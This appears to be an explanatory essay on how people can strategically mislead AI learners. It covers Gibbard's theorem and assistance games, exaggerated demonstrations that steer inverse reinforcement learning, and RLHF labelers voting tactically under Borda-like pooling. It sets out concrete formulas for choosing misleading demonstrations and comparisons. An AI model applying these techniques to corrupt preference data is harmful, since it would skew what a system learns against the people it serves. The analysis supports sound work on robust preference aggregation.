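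*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the result from ballots to actions of any kind, provided that there are finitely many people, actions and outcomes. In any straightforward game form, each person can be limited to a set of actions that includes a dominant one for every set of values they might have, such that the restricted game form is a lottery over unilateral and duple ones. The theorem covers Ann and Ben's robot if it rounds their numbers, for example to two decimal places. Their dominant strategies are the three claims that put all the weight on one job. If they use only these, the robot does their shared favourite when they agree and flips a coin when they do not, which is a random dictatorship. The designer built the robot to add up how much people care, but strategic people never give it that information.

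Rules that use stated strengths of preference cannot do much better. Hylland proved this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, gave a more transparent proof for people who each have a single favourite. Their version covers rules that take people's numerical values and may use chance. If there are at least three options and such a rule always picks an option when everyone likes it best, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a random dictatorship. They prove this first for two people, then extend it to larger groups by treating two members as one person and later separating them.

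Dutta and colleagues also give an example of how poor the outcome of a random dictatorship can be. A thousand people choose among 1,001 options. Each person has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never picks. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 0.6, the shared second choice at 0.4 and the rest at 0. If each person is equally likely to be the dictator, a random dictatorship gives each person 0.0006 on average, while the shared second choice would give everyone 0.4.

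Hylland's theorem leaves a small gap because it applies only if people's values for two options can be arbitrarily close. Dutta and colleagues found a better scheme for two people and three options when different values must differ by some minimum amount. Suppose Ann and Ben can only value jobs at 0, 1, 2 or 3, so their values become (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3). The scheme can then give the garden and the workshop a probability of 3/8 each and the kitchen 1/4, and neither person gains by lying. Ann could raise the garden's chance to 1/2 by rating the kitchen lower, but this would also raise the workshop's chance to 1/2. On the original scale, each of them gets 0.325 instead of 0.3. The gain shrinks as the scale becomes finer. If people could use whole numbers from 0 to 100, this scheme could give the kitchen a chance of only about 1%.

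### Multi-principal assistance games

In a *multi-principal assistance game*, the robot tries to maximise social welfare without knowing anyone's reward function at the start. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues measure social welfare by the sum of people's true rewards, but note that it could instead be the reward of the worst-off person.

Fickinger and colleagues connect these games with Gibbard's theorem by studying a simpler type, *multi-principal apprenticeship learning*, in which the people act before the robot does. There are finitely many states and actions, known probabilities for moving between states, and a fixed number of steps. In the December version, each person provides one trajectory. A function g turns every combination of trajectories into a probability distribution over what the robot will do, and each person chooses the trajectory that gives them the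 highest expected reward from the robot's behaviour. Because the number of possible trajectories is finite, they conclude that g is a game form and that the 1978 theorem applies. On their account, a straightforward learner can only be a lottery over rules that either limit the robot to two trajectories or let one person choose.

The July 2020 paper adds something that ordinary voting lacks. A person who demonstrates a job also gets some benefit from doing it. The total utility of person h is

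U = α × (reward from h's own demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the robot then does)

The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations the person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem when α is "sufficiently small", meaning that the demonstration matters little compared with what the robot does later.

How small that is depends on people's preferences. Suppose a third resident, Cal, values the garden, kitchen and workshop at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Each resident does one job while the robot watches, and the robot then does the job that the most residents did, settling ties in alphabetical order. If everyone does their favourite, the three jobs tie and the robot does the garden, which is worth nothing to Ben. If Ben cleans the kitchen instead, the robot does too. Unlike Ann in the two-person game, Ben has no dominant strategy,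 because if Cal worked in the workshop, Ben would do best to work there as well. Conitzer and Walsh use an election with the same structure as this example to introduce strategic voting.

An honest demonstration gives Ben 0.6α, since he enjoys only his own work. Cleaning the kitchen gives him 0.4α + 0.4(1 − α), which is 0.4. Ben therefore does better by misleading the robot whenever α is below 2/3. If he valued the kitchen at 0.49 and the workshop at 0.51, the threshold would be about 0.96. For a robot that watches people once and then works for them for years, α would be close to zero.

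A robot that learns from one choice per person may miss a compromise that is best for the group, even when everyone is honest. Ann will do the garden whether she values the kitchen at 0.4 or at 0.1, so one demonstration cannot show the robot how much she likes her second choice. Fickinger and colleagues make this point with the values (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6).

Fickinger and colleagues also state that the impossibility result still holds if rewards must be whole numbers below a fixed limit. This is true of one-step choices without chance if the limit is high enough for people to express every ranking. But they make the claim about the 1978 theorem, which allows chance, and the scheme that gives the kitchen a probability of 1/4 is a counterexample. That scheme is strategyproof for people who each have a single favourite and value jobs at whole numbers from 0 to 3, but it is not a lottery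 over unilateral and duple rules.

Later researchers have applied the theorem to other kinds of feedback. For example, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to comparisons between outputs by translating the learning problem into a vote.

### Rewards that add up over time

Gibbard's theorem applies only if people could have any preferences over the outcomes, even when the number of trajectories is finite. These games don't meet that condition, because a person's reward for a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which rules out many rankings.

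Suppose the robot has two free afternoons. Someone who values an afternoon of its work in the garden at *x* and one in the kitchen at *y* values two in the garden at 2*x*, two in the kitchen at 2*y* and one of each at *x* + *y*. Since *x* + *y* always lies between 2*x* and 2*y*, the model cannot represent a person who likes variety and strictly prefers one of each to both alternatives. It also requires everyone to be indifferent about which job comes first.

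This restriction allows rules that the theorem would otherwise exclude. Suppose Ann chooses the job for the first afternoon and Ben chooses the job for the second. Each does best by naming their favourite, whatever the other does, because they cannot change the amount that the other person's afternoon adds. Honesty is therefore dominant. The robot could follow any of nine plans, and neither Ann nor Ben can choose the whole plan. The July paper's theorem for rules without chance allows only dictatorships and rules limited to two trajectories, so taking turns is a counterexample to it. Taking turns is also a counterexample to the version with chance, because a rule that never uses chance cannot be a lottery over different rules.

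Taking turns still leaves out the compromise, however. Ann gets 0.6 from her afternoon and nothing from Ben's, an average of 0.3 per afternoon, the same as from the coin flip. Two afternoons in the kitchen would have given each of them an average of 0.4.

Dividing the robot's time matches the coin flip because, when the robot can choose any job every afternoon, the share of time it spends on a job affects people's rewards exactly as the probability of that job would in a single afternoon. A rule for dividing time is then mathematically equivalent to a rule for choosing a lottery, so Hylland's theorem applies to it. If there are at least three jobs, each person has a single favourite, and the robot must spend all its time on a job whenever everyone likes it best, the only strategyproof rules are those that in effect give each person control of a fixed share of the time, at least on average.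 Fickinger and colleagues' conclusion needs correcting for repeated choices like this, but the compromise is still lost.

The objection does not apply when there is only a single afternoon, because people can attach any value to each of the three jobs. Every ranking is therefore possible, and Gibbard's theorem applies without modification. The same is true if the robot must commit at the start to one of several routes that have no steps in common, because people can value each route independently.

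Many tasks fall between these cases. When a robot crosses a room, each step affects where it can go next, and many paths share some squares but not others. The possible rankings of the paths depend on the room's layout, so an impossibility result for such a task needs its own argument. Fickinger and colleagues discuss restrictions on preferences but reject them because reward functions for real tasks can have many separate peaks. That is a good reason not to assume that everyone's preferences fall along a line, but adding up rewards step by step still restricts the possible rankings, however many peaks there are.

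### What the theorem leaves open

Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that someone could gain by lying in at least one situation, which might be rare. Conitzer and Walsh describe several attempts to measure how common such situations are. Mossel and Rácz (2012) studied rules that differ from every unmanipulable rule in at least some fraction ε of cases. They proved that if people's rankings are drawn at random, the chance that somebody can gain by lying falls no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the number of people, the number of options and 1/ε. So opportunities to gain by lying do not become exponentially rare as the group grows, but they could still be very rare in a group of a million.

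Groups that coordinate have more influence. For a large class of voting rules, and under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed, Xia and Conitzer (2008) found a threshold at the square root of the number of voters. As the electorate grows, a group that grows more slowly than this square root has a chance of being able to change the result that falls towards zero, while for a group that grows faster, the chance rises towards certainty. The square root of a million is a thousand, so a fairly small organised minority could matter. However, these results mostly assume random preferences, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that real preferences have a good deal of structure.

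Lying can also require information about other people. Ann could tell that (1, 0, 0) was her best claim without knowing anything about Ben, but in the three-person game Ben had to know what Cal would do. If Ben cleaned the kitchen expecting Cal to do the same, but Cal worked in the workshop, all three jobs would tie and the robot would do the garden. If Ben had been honest, the robot would have worked in the workshop, so he would lose the whole 0.6 he could have had from the robot's work. Much of the research on voting assumes that a manipulator knows everyone else's vote, which Conitzer and Walsh consider a strong assumption.

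Another possible obstacle is working out which lie to tell. Under some voting rules, finding a vote that makes a particular candidate win is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases. Conitzer and Walsh report experiments in which an algorithm often found successful manipulations of this rule quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. A demonstrator facing a learner that matches feature counts has an easier task, because Fickinger and colleagues give an efficient method for computing a misleading demonstration.

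Lying can also make the group better off. When all three residents are honest, the robot does the garden, which is worth 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8 to them in total. When Ben misleads it, the robot cleans the kitchen, which is worth 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.4. Ann loses 0.2, while Ben and Cal gain 0.4 each. Ben's lie happened to correct for the robot's poor rule.

Conitzer and Walsh list several problems with strategic voting that can remain even when a good option wins. People who know less about what others will do have less influence, and everyone puts effort into tactics instead of something more useful. Nobody can tell how popular the losing options really were, either. After watching Ben in the kitchen, the robot has no evidence that anybody wants the workshop cleaned, and it will lack that information on the next free afternoon, when the kitchen is already clean.

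## Misleading a machine by demonstration

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues described a way to find demonstrations that lead maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a false conclusion. Their method targets a learner that pools demonstrations, fitting a single reward function to everyone's behaviour as if one person had produced all of it. Ziebart and colleagues had pooled taxi drivers' trips in this way to learn a "collective utility function".

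### What a pooled learner matches

Suppose that N people each give one demonstration, and write φ(τᵢ) for the feature counts of person i's trajectory. The learner looks for the weights ω that make the demonstrations most probable. In the noisily optimal model, a trajectory τ has probability e^(ω·φ(τ)) / Z(ω), where ω·φ(τ) is its reward and Z(ω) is the sum of e^(ω·φ) over all possible trajectories. The logarithm of the probability of all N demonstrations is therefore

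L(ω) = ω·φ(τ₁) + … + ω·φ(τ_N) − N log Z(ω)

If the learner raises the weight on one feature slightly, the first N terms grow in proportion to the total count of that feature in the demonstrations. The last term subtracts N times the count that the model itself expects, because that expected count is the slope of log Z. At the best weights the two effects cancel for every feature, which gives the *matching condition*:

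expected counts under the learned model = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same condition and derive the reward weights from it. They require the counts to match, then choose the most random behaviour that does this. Where chance affects what happens next, they recommend a variant called maximum causal entropy, because the original method is biased towards risky actions. The variant has the same matching condition, so it should be open to the same manipulation.

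Now let φ* be the counts that the model would expect from someone with person i's true weights. These are person i's ideal counts, and person i wants the average to equal them. Multiplying the matching condition by N and moving everyone else's counts to the other side gives the demonstration that achieves this:

φ(τᵢ) = N × φ* − the sum of everyone else's counts

If no possible behaviour has these counts, Fickinger and colleagues have the demonstrator get as close as possible, measured by squared distance.

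### Two people and one feature

Suppose a robot watches Ann and Ben each divide ten hours of work between the garden and the kitchen. The only feature is the share of time spent in the garden. Ann wants the robot to spend 0.6 of its time there, Ben wants 0.2, and each is less happy the further the robot's share is from their ideal. The robot divides its time as the learned model predicts, so its share is the average of the two demonstrations.

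If both are honest, the robot spends 0.4 of its time in the garden. Ann's formula gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 as the share she should show, so she works in the garden for all ten hours. The robot then spends 0.6 of its time there, as she wanted.

Ben can respond. With Ann at 1.0, his formula gives 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.6, which is impossible, so he shows 0, the closest he can get. Ann would now like to show 1.2, but she is already at the limit. Neither can do better by changing only their own demonstration.

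| Ann shows | Ben shows | Robot's share | Distance from Ann's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ann ends up better off than if both had been honest, and Ben ends up worse off, because Ann had more room to exaggerate. The final demonstrations contain very little information about what either person wants, because any two people whose ideals lie on opposite sides of 0.5 will end up at 1 and 0, whether they want 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.9 and 0.1. When a learner pools the two demonstrations, they look like those of one person with no preference between the two jobs.

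Exaggeration can even reverse the preference a person shows. If Ben's ideal were 0.8, he would show 1.0 and Ann would show 0.2. She prefers a little more gardening than cooking and cleaning, but she would act as if she preferred much less, to offset Ben's exaggeration.

In a larger group, each person has less influence. Suppose nine other people each show 0.2. If Ann honestly shows 0.6, the average is (9 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.24. By her formula, she would need to show 10 × 0.6 − 1.8 = 4.2 to bring the average to 0.6, but that is more than four times the hours available. Showing 1.0 raises the average only to 0.28. People who coordinate can regain the influence Ann had over Ben. If five of the ten people want 0.6 and the other five show 0.2, the five can raise the average from 0.4 to 0.6 by all showing 1.0.

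This protection comes from pooling. Fickinger and colleagues also describe a learner that infers each person's reward separately and then adds them together. If Ann spends every hour in the garden, a higher garden weight always fits her behaviour better, so her inferred weight grows without limit. Unless the designer caps the weights, she can outweigh the other nine on her own.

### When the robot optimises what it has learned

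Ann's wish for a particular balance does not fit the reward functions that the learner uses. These add up rewards hour by hour, so if an hour in the garden is worth more to her than an hour in the kitchen, ten hours in the garden are worth more than six. Someone with such a reward function has no reason to mislead a robot that reproduces the average. Their reward from the robot is the average of what all the demonstrations would be worth to them, and they control only one demonstration. Their best choice is therefore to demonstrate the trajectory they like most, whatever the others do, as an expert working alone would. The robot behaves like a random dictatorship, copying each person with probability 1/N.

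After learning a reward function, the robot in the July paper takes the further step of following the policy with the highest reward under that function, and this step makes lying advantageous. With the three residents Ann, Ben and Cal, such a robot always does the job that most of them demonstrated, which gave Ben a reason to clean the kitchen instead of the workshop. A robot that reproduced the average of the demonstrations would give him no such reason. If all three demonstrated their favourites, it would do each job a third of the time, which is worth 0.33 to Ben on average. He would get only 0.27 if he switched to the kitchen.

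With a robot like this, a demonstrator who uses the formula to hit the target makes the learner infer the demonstrator's own weights, so the robot works entirely for that person. In the model, someone who spends 0.6 of their time in the garden values an hour there about 0.41 more than an hour in the kitchen. The honest average of 0.4 gives a difference of about −0.41, so the robot would spend all its time in the kitchen. When Ann demonstrates 1.0, the learner infers her weight exactly, and the robot spends all its time in the garden.

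In a group of ten, Ann's influence also becomes more like a voter's, rarely affecting the result but sometimes deciding it. Moving the average from 0.24 to 0.28 does not change the behavior of a robot that works wherever the weight is higher. Her exaggeration matters only if the other nine average between about 0.44 and 0.49, and then it changes everything the robot does.

### The gridworld experiment

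Fickinger and colleagues tested their method on a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40-step trajectories. Two simulated people each gave one trajectory, and the robot pooled them, learned a reward function and optimised it. The second person had weights of (0.9, 1, 0), so they liked the second feature slightly more than the first and got nothing from the third. A solver searched for the second person's best demonstration, counting both the reward from the demonstration itself and its effect on the robot.

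The second person did best to demonstrate honestly against a partner with weights (1, 0, 0), but the solver chose a different trajectory from the honest one against a partner with weights (0, 0, 1). This is probably because the first partner wanted something the second person valued almost as much as their own favourite, while the other partner wanted something worthless to the second person. Because the best demonstration depended on the partner, the second person had no dominant strategy and the learner was not straightforward.

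The experiment shows that a widely used method can reward deception, but it is one example with simulated people. In a similar gridworld in the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues found that social welfare was significantly higher when the second person stayed honest because they would lose too much by giving a bad demonstration.

### The same formula for teaching and misleading

The solver closely resembles one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had built in 2016 to help a person teach a robot. Both choose a demonstration by trading off its immediate reward against its distance from a target:

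- Teaching one robot alone: reward of the demonstration − η × (distance from φ*)²
- Misleading a robot that also watches someone else: reward of the demonstration − λ × (distance from 2φ* − the other person's counts)²

The constants η and λ set how much the robot's later behaviour matters. With N people, the second target becomes N × φ* minus everyone else's counts. When N is 1, it is just φ*, so teaching is the special case in which there are no other people's counts to offset. Deceivers and good teachers both depart from expert behaviour because they want the robot to end up with their own weights, so a designer cannot detect deception just by looking for such departures.

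Both solvers use squared distance as a substitute for *regret*, the reward lost because the robot acts on its estimate instead of the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that regret was the correct measure but took a lot of computation. Squared distance worked well for teaching, but it is less reliable for misleading, because often no possible demonstration reaches the target, and the closest one may not benefit the demonstrator most.

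The three residents provide a counterexample. For the garden, kitchen and workshop, the learner's model gives Ben ideal counts of about 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. His target is three times these numbers minus Ann's and Cal's demonstrations, or −0.30, 0.04 and 1.27. The closest single job is the workshop, so the formula selects Ben's honest demonstration, although he would gain 0.4 by demonstrating the kitchen. In July, Fickinger and colleagues called the solver heuristic and its answers approximate. In December they made the stronger claim that a person's best response "can be computed in polynomial time", but their argument establishes only that a person can quickly compute the demonstration closest to the target.

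### Whether manipulation is hard to compute

The December claim was a reply to an old hope in voting theory. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards lying, and asked whether a voter could work out the right lie in a reasonable time. They found that under many common rules a voter can do this by putting the favoured candidate first, then filling each lower place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking the favourite.

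Bartholdi and colleagues found an exception in a rule that resembles the tie-breaks used in chess tournaments. Candidates score by winning head-to-head contests, and a tie goes to the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Ranking a weak candidate higher can then help a strong one who has beaten them, so a voter cannot fill the places on a strategic ballot one at a time. They proved that manipulating this rule is NP-hard, and compared their aim to that of cryptography, which should be easy to use and hard to abuse. But they acknowledged that their proof covered only the worst case and that effective shortcuts might exist.

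Later research mostly supported that worry. In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) reviewed more than two decades of work and reported that the attempts to find a reasonable rule that is *usually* hard to manipulate all suggested that none exists, though they did not consider the question settled. The argument from difficulty is still in use, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) starts from it to study how people could manipulate the leaderboards that rank AI models.

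Finding a misleading demonstration can take little computation, although it can seem harder than finding a misleading vote. Someone who can move in four directions for 40 steps has 4^40, or about 10^24, possible sequences of moves. Fickinger and colleagues avoid searching through them by having a solver choose how often, on average, the person is in each square and takes each action at each step. The chance of being in a square at one step must equal the chance of having moved there from the step before. On a grid of 30 squares with four moves, this leaves 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 numbers to choose. Because the constraints are linear and the objective is a squared distance, standard algorithms can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In their gridworld, the solver took very little time.

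### One trajectory or an average

The frequencies describe average behaviour, but in the December paper each person gives only a single trajectory. In the room with the rug, the straight path had counts of (1, 3, 4) for the door, rug squares and steps, and the detour had (1, 0, 8). If these are the only two paths and the target is (1, 1.5, 6), someone who flips a coin between them hits the target on average, but any single walk misses it by 2.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that their own formula compared one trajectory with an average over many.

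Finding the best single trajectory can be hard in the sense that Bartholdi and colleagues meant. Suppose a corridor has a series of forks, where one branch of each fork adds some whole number to a feature count and the other adds nothing. Deciding whether any route reaches exactly half of the possible total is the same as deciding whether some of the numbers add up to half of their sum. Faliszewski and Procaccia use this problem, called PARTITION, as their example of an NP-hard problem. A polynomial-time guarantee for average behaviour therefore does not carry over to single trajectories.

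*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) describes a similar contrast in planning on a budget. Computing the best policy is easy if it may randomise and has to stay within budget only on average, but NP-hard if it must be deterministic. McMahan's algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time when there is one budget, but with more than one the problem is provably inapproximable. Matching several feature counts resembles meeting several budgets, though McMahan's results do not cover demonstrations.

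None of this gives much protection in practice. Faliszewski and Procaccia note that PARTITION is easy when the numbers are small, and that good approximate answers are easy to find even when the numbers are large. If each square on the 5 by 6 grid either has a feature or lacks it, every count after 40 steps is a whole number from 0 to 40. A program can then track every combination of square and counts, at most about two million at each step, and find the best single trajectory exactly. A person who may give several demonstrations can use their average, which is even simpler. In the room, one walk across the rug and one around it average exactly (1, 1.5, 6).

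### What a demonstrator has to know

To use the formula, a manipulator must know the sum of everyone else's feature counts. Bartholdi and colleagues also assumed that the manipulator knew how everyone else would vote. They defended this as the conservative choice for someone trying to protect an election, because if lying is hard with full information, it must also be hard with less. But lying could be easy with full information and still be hard without it, so Fickinger and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about people who have to guess.

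A wrong guess can leave Ann worse off than honesty would. If she expects Ben to show 0.2 and shows 1.0, but Ben actually shows 0.6, a robot that reproduces the average will spend 0.8 of its time in the garden. Honesty would have given her exactly 0.6. With nine others instead of one, she should show 1.0 whenever their average is below about 0.56, and this threshold approaches her ideal of 0.6 as the group grows. In a large group, she therefore needs to know only whether the others want more or less gardening than she does, which neighbours can often tell.

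She also has to know how the robot learns, including which features it uses and whether it pools. The number of features may matter too. The gridworld manipulation used three features, and in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' teaching experiment, the advantage of teaching was smaller with ten features than with three on two of the three measures.

The most important restriction is that the reward must be linear. Gleave and Toyer explain that a learner which maximises the probability of the demonstrations can also fit non-linear reward functions, including neural networks. When it does, it has no fixed list of counts to match, so a demonstrator cannot find a target by subtraction. A demonstrator with access to a copy of the learner could still try different demonstrations on it and keep the one that worked best. Others could follow the rule of thumb that Fickinger and colleagues draw from their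 formula, which is to exaggerate how much they like or dislike something.

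## Misleading a machine through comparisons and ratings

Labelers can mislead a machine more easily than demonstrators can, because they only have to pick the answer they don't prefer, while a demonstrator has to perform the misleading behavior. Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually train the learner on all the labelers' answers together, without including who gave each one. Combining answers this way works like an election, and labelers who understand it can vote tactically.

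### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the voting rule as the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs of options equally often, and a reward function flexible enough to give each option any score. Under these assumptions, the fitted rewards put the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

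The reason is a matching condition like the one for demonstrations. At the best fit, the Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each option as the option has in the data. If option *a* has a higher fitted reward than option *b*, the model predicts that *a* will do better than *b* against every third option and win most contests between the two. So *a* must have more total wins in the data, and an option's total wins are its Borda score.

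Suppose five labelers rank three possible answers to a question, and each ranking gives two points to the first answer, one to the second, and none to the third. Three labelers prefer x, then y, then z, and two prefer y, then x, then z. If everyone is honest, x scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, y scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and z scores 0. The two who prefer y can change the result by claiming the ranking y, z, x. Then x loses two points, and y wins by 7 to 6.

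| What the labelers claim | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | x |
| The two claim y, z, x | 6 | 7 | 2 | y |
| The two claim y, z, x and the three claim x, z, y | 6 | 4 | 5 | x |

The two labelers lie only when they compare x with z, the answer that everyone ranks last. A developer who checked the comparisons between x and y would find nothing wrong, and 60% of those comparisons favour x. Yet the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for x, 1.55 for y and 0 for z, so the model predicts that people will prefer y to x 58% of the time.

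The majority can retaliate by ranking y last. Then x wins again, but z finishes only one point behind. With two labelers on each side, the same tactics produce a three-way tie, and the machine might give z, the answer everyone thinks is worst.

A developer could use a different voting rule without collecting new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons are also enough to compute Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. In the example, x beats both y and z by three votes to two even after the lie, so it would still win. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to Copeland's rule once it has a way to break ties, so other lies will work in other cases.

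The lie helps the liars only because the machine always picks the option with the highest reward. Suppose it instead drew two of the three answers at random, drew a labeler at random, and used whichever answer that labeler preferred. With honest labelers, it would use x with probability 8/15 and y with probability 7/15. The lie would shift a probability of 2/15 from x to z and leave y's unchanged, so the liars would end up worse off. A robot that copies the average demonstration instead of optimising removes the motive to lie in much the same way.

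Real training data fit the theorem less closely, because labelers see only some of the possible pairs and cannot lie about the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred the incentive to lie from the well-known fact that Borda voters can gain by misreporting, but did not test whether labelers would exploit the rule. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible rewards for each output. It can therefore flag outputs on which the answers conflict, but it would flag honest disagreement and lies alike. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that preference learning can amount to a Borda count even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. They list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

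### Ratings and strength of feeling

If labelers always choose the option they prefer, their pooled comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose one labeler prefers *b* to *a* by 3 points and another prefers *a* to *b* by 1. The data contain one vote for each option, and would be the same if the margins were swapped. But *b* is better for the two labelers overall in the first case, and *a* is better in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no method can always recover average rewards from such data.

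The main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. All the users answer honestly, but most come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This seriously harms the students who need them.

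Numerical ratings would fix this as long as people stay honest, because they let the minority show how strongly it needs the information. If the system fits ratings by least squares, its estimate for each option is the average rating. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so the chatbot includes the information. But if the richer 80% all exaggerate and claim to lose more than 2.5 points, the average becomes negative and the chatbot leaves it out.

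The learner can also infer from comparisons how strongly each labeler feels, if it fits a separate model to each one and their choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler can then fake a strong preference by answering more consistently.

### Averaging people's weights

Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to build a system in which each person's model is a set of weights on 23 features of an accident. These features include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and the number of victims of each of 20 types. The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million people. For two-option dilemmas, the averaged model's choice matched that of a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time.

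People who contribute to such an average can pull it towards their own view. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses this using a model with a majority and a minority, in which everyone in a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights are represented as an arrow of length 1. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves a person's choices unchanged. The groups report their arrows directly, and the system averages them in proportion to group size. The options are spread evenly in all directions, so the share of pairs of options on which two groups disagree equals the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. For example, groups whose arrows are 90° apart disagree on half of all pairs.

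The fixed length makes the system harder to manipulate, because it stops people from gaining influence by claiming larger weights. The fitting step that Noothigattu and colleagues describe has no such limit. Their data contain only about 14 comparisons per person, which is fewer than the number of weights. Some set of weights will therefore usually fit all of a person's answers, and those weights can then grow without limit, as Ann's garden weight did.

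Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. The share it wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins if all are honest | Disputes it wins in equilibrium |
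|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 0% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 0% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | No stable outcome |

The more the groups disagree, the more their arrows cancel out, and what remains points mostly the majority's way.

A minority can do better by lying while the majority stays honest. If its share of the population is α, it can turn the average away from the majority's arrow by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), which is about 25° for a minority of 30%. To reach that maximum, it reports an arrow at right angles to the resulting average. When the groups are 60° apart, this raises the share of disputes that a 30% minority wins from 28% to 42%.

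The majority has a stronger reply because, whatever the minority reports, it can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where it wants. Its larger numbers let it cancel the minority's sideways pull with some weight left over. Feffer and colleagues look for a *pure-strategy equilibrium*, a pair of definite reports in which neither group would gain by changing its own. In any such equilibrium, the majority must get its way in every dispute, since otherwise it would change its report.

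In the 120° case, the majority's true arrow is at 0° and the minority's is at 120°. In equilibrium, the minority reports 90° and the majority reports about −25.4°. The majority's sideways pull, 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, cancels the minority's, 0.3 × sin 90° = 0.3, so the average points to 0°. The minority also reports 90° when its true arrow is at 60°, so it exaggerates its disagreement in that case and understates it in this one.

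This equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° minus the minority's maximum pull. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and about 125° for one of 45%. Beyond it, each group keeps changing its report in response to the other. At 170°, for example, the majority leans to one side to cancel the minority's pull. The average is then closer to the minority's arrow going the other way round the circle, so the minority starts pulling in that direction. The majority then leans the other way, and the minority switches back. Feffer and colleagues do not analyse random choices of reports, so their result leaves the outcome open when nearly equal groups strongly disagree.

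Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups do not have to coordinate, because individuals only need to know the direction of the average and the relative sizes of the groups. There is good reason to believe this for large groups. If the average lay between the two groups' arrows, each person would do best to pull it sideways towards their own side, and the larger group would move it. But in a population of 1.3 million, each person's pull is tiny, so few people would bother to work out the best lie.

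The assumption that everyone in a group agrees matters more. Feffer and colleagues say that the problems would not simply disappear if preferences varied within groups, but their theorems do not cover that case. The preferences of real groups also overlap. For example, someone who would sacrifice pedestrians and someone who would sacrifice passengers may both want as few deaths as possible.

### Two methods that model each labeler

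Some newer RLHF methods estimate a separate reward function for each labeler, or each type of labeler, so that a single pooled model does not hide their disagreements. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two of these methods give labelers an incentive to lie, assuming there is enough data to estimate everyone's weights exactly. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and colleagues, maximises total reward, using cautious estimates to guard against uncertainty. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

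In their first example, two labelers care about different features of a chatbot's answers. The labelers are called Ann and Ben here, and the features humour and detail. Ann cares only about humour, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares only about detail, so his are (0, 1). Answer *a* has half a unit of each feature, and answer *b* has three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail.

| | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | True total | Total if Ann reports (1, −1) |
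|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Answer *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 |

If Ann is honest, the system gives answer *a* and she gets 1/2. If she pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, the system gives answer *b* and she gets 3/4, while Ben gets nothing. She can do this without stating any weights, by answering comparisons as someone with weights of (1, −1) would. For example, she would choose *b* over *a* 68% of the time instead of 56%, and she would favour the less detailed of two equally funny answers instead of choosing at random.

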